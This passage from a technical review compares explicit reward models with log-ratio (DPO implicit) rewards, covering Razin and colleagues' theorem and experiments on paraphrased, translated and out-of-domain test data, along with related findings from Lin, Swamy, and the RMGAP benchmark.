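The log-ratio reward gives "sure" and "never" the same score, because both lose the same share of their probability when "yes" gains so much. Further training on "yes" and "no" would never separate them. The explicit model ranks them correctly, even though neither word appeared in its training data.

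This example is a small case of Theorem 2 by Razin and colleagues. With fixed representations and one-token responses, the accuracy of a log-ratio reward on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can do better if its representations separate good responses from bad ones. Razin and colleagues contrast this with a proof by Im and Li that log-ratio rewards can generalise to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same. In the example, a model trained on enough questions could learn when to answer "yes" or "no", but this would not help it rank "sure" and "never".

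In real training, all the layers change, and longer responses share many tokens, so the theorem does not apply directly. To test whether the effect still occurs, the researchers trained four small language models on 80 statements to prefer agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", to disagreeing ones. Both the log-ratio and explicit rewards then ranked the same responses perfectly on 40 new statements. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit rewards still ranked them perfectly, but the log-ratio rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

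An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the model had learned something that made the log-ratio rewards favour the wrong responses. It may have learned to make "My" an unlikely first word, because half of the disagreeing responses in training began with "My judgement". That would have penalised every agreeing paraphrase, since they all began with "My response". This explanation supports the idea that log-ratio rewards rely on particular tokens, but it also means that other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

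### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

A larger experiment used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, and another on 1,000 comparisons of solutions to math problems from the RewardMATH dataset. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and to translate them into French and Spanish. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

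| Test data | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: log-ratio | Trained on mathematics: explicit | Trained on mathematics: log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
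| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The RewardBench mathematics row gives the most striking support for their explanation. After training on other mathematics problems, the explicit models were almost perfect, while the log-ratio rewards did little better than guessing and were 22 points less accurate than when trained on chat. The log-ratio rewards seem to have learned features of the RewardMATH solutions that did not carry over to solutions written differently.

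The translation results are harder to reconcile with the idea that log-ratio rewards rely on specific tokens. Translating a response changes nearly all of its tokens, so a reward that relied on them should become much less accurate. The accuracy of the log-ratio rewards trained on chat fell by only about 3 points in French and Spanish, while that of the explicit models fell by 9 to 11 points. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward by 6 to 7 points. The explicit models were still more accurate on every version, but their advantage was largest on the original responses and the paraphrases. Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original test set by arguing that new responses from the same dataset also express similar content in different words. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the gap is smaller for translations, which change the most words.

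When tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on, log-ratio rewards often did as well as explicit reward models or better. After training on chat, they beat the explicit models by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 8 on code, and after training on mathematics they were 14 points ahead on code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. This advantage may not be general. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, a Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench with an explicit reward and 71.7% with a log-ratio reward. Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 training samples, fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues, which may partly explain why the results differ. When they trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the log-ratio reward scored higher, at 73.6% against 62.0%.

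Razin and colleagues also tested whether other differences between the two kinds of reward explain the gap in accuracy, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An explicit model normally uses only the representation at the end of a response, while a log-ratio depends on the representation at every token. Giving the explicit model the average representation over all tokens did not remove the gap, and neither did dropping the reference policy from the log-ratio. A third kind of reward model prompts the language model to judge whether a response is good and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. It too was more accurate than the log-ratio on paraphrases and translations. This suggests that the log-ratio's lower accuracy comes from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, rather than from using token probabilities in general.

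The log-ratio reward's reliance on tokens could also explain the two tests in which Swamy and colleagues found almost no benefit from an explicit reward model. There are few ways to word the same content in a two-word summary, and ROUGE-L gives higher scores for particular words, so a reward that tracks words should do well on it. The two explanations could both be right, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

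*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its ranking of the same responses to suit the prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 tasks, each with four responses that differ in style, such as how formal, detailed or technical they are. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation suitable for teenagers.

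Tülu 3, a family of openly released models, includes an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model, each with 8 billion parameters. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the log-ratio reward 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The explicit model picked the best of the four responses 39.3% of the time and the log-ratio reward 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Zhou and Li also report that the explicit model's rankings were more consistent when they reworded the prompts. They tested existing models instead of training a matched pair, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. But the result is in the same direction as Lin and colleagues' results on unfamiliar datasets.
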